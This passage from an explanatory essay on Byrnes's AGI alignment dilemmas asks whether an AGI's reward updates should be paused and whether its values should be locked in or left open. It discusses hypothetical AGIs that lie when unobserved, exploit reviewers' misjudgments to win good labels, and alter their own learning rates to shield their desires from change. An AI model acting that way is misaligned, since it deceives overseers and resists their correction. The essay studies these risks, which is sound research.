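From this he had come to associate paused updates with kindness in general, but he corrected that conclusion in 2026. In *Notes*, he says that pausing doesn't solve the Omega problem. The solution depends on the reward function responding to the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy. Pausing alone produces things like phobias and aversion to risk. *Perils* had already described how this happens with spiders. If the mere idea of a spider alarms someone, the alarm confirms the brain's own prediction, and thousands of harmless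 garden spiders may not correct it.

The correction also applies to honesty. If the AGI has learned to fear getting caught, pausing the labels would preserve that fear. The AGI might then avoid every statement that a reviewer could question, including true ones, and still lie when nobody could check.

### Locking in values or leaving them open

Byrnes describes a related problem for values in general, which he calls the value drift dilemma. If engineers don't lock in any of an AGI's present values, such as the belief that torture is bad and the dislike that goes with it, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking them in prevents moral growth, and the fixed values may fail when the world no longer resembles the one they came from.

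Locking in an AGI's values could also lock in moral mistakes. One of Byrnes's commenters pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw little wrong with it. An AGI with the locked values of that time might still defend slavery. But the same commenter noted that ancient Egyptians would think badly of us for not worshipping Ra, and that we would feel confident they would come round to our view whether or not we were right. Someone who leaves an AGI's values open therefore can't count on its later values being better, and may not even agree with it about what "better" means.

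Precise values might be safer to lock in than vague ones. Byrnes says that this line of research is not obviously doomed, but he knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other dangerous AGIs. Honesty seems to fail the first of these conditions, judging by the report on the reactor.

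The AGI might also make the decision itself. Byrnes has never smoked because he expects he would enjoy it and become addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, since he avoids an experience to keep it from changing his desires. Similarly, someone in the middle of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. An AGI with plans for the distant future would usually have the same reason to protect its desires, and it could do so more directly by changing its own learning rates. This would be good if the AGI already liked honesty, but it could also preserve an unwanted liking for getting the label.

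Which of these the AGI had learned to like could depend on the order of its lessons or on chance. An AGI that kept adapting to its reward function would be easier to predict in one respect, because engineers could read the function and ask what would score highly.

Byrnes doesn't think every agent must protect its desires from change. People often welcome changes in what they want and say they have grown wiser, although he admits that they may only be making the best of changes they can't prevent. A commenter doubted that this would hold for an AGI much smarter than any human, since people may accept such changes only because they don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting those goals.

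### Byrnes's tentative choice

Byrnes says that, for both dilemmas, he kept rejecting one plan because of one problem and its replacement because of the other. He now regards the dilemmas as unavoidable, and thinks humanity would face them even if nobody could build AGI. If he has to choose, he leans towards letting the AGI's desires keep updating and leaving its values mostly open.

One reason he gives is that people already live this way. Another is that an AGI could use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. He also expects his preferred plan, an AGI that only studies the world and advises people, to postpone part of the problem, since the AGI would start thinking about strange new technologies before anyone had built them. But he accepts that the plan would not postpone all of it. Careful philosophical thought could overturn an AGI's concepts without any new technology, as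 Dai's examples suggest.

Much can be said against this choice. Byrnes himself wrote in 2025 that people who worry about over-sculpting mildly agree that it would lead to blatant disasters but disagree about how bad under-sculpting would be. He expects both to be bad, but someone who thought a fixed liking would cause only mild problems should prefer to stop the updates.

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. A person's innate drives keep correcting their likings without relying on reviewers the person can fool, and few people can take control of whatever rewards them. The AGI in the example has already found reports that its reviewers misjudge, and it would find more as it became more capable.

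The argument from foresight works only if the AGI likes honesty at the time, because an AGI that had already come to prefer false accounts would have no reason to go back. An AGI that likes honesty might notice that false accounts were getting good labels and refuse to write more, as Byrnes refuses cigarettes. This would limit its own updates, but its concept of honesty could still change as it learned.

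As a compromise, the engineers could let labels change the AGI's likings only on subjects that the reviewers understand. This should prevent the drift towards false accounts of the new material. But a commenter on *Perils* warned that describing the problems as too much and too little sculpting wrongly suggests a safe middle, when an AGI can have both problems at once. The labels would still reward the AGI for seeming honest on subjects the reviewers understand, and it would have to decide for itself what honesty required on the rest.
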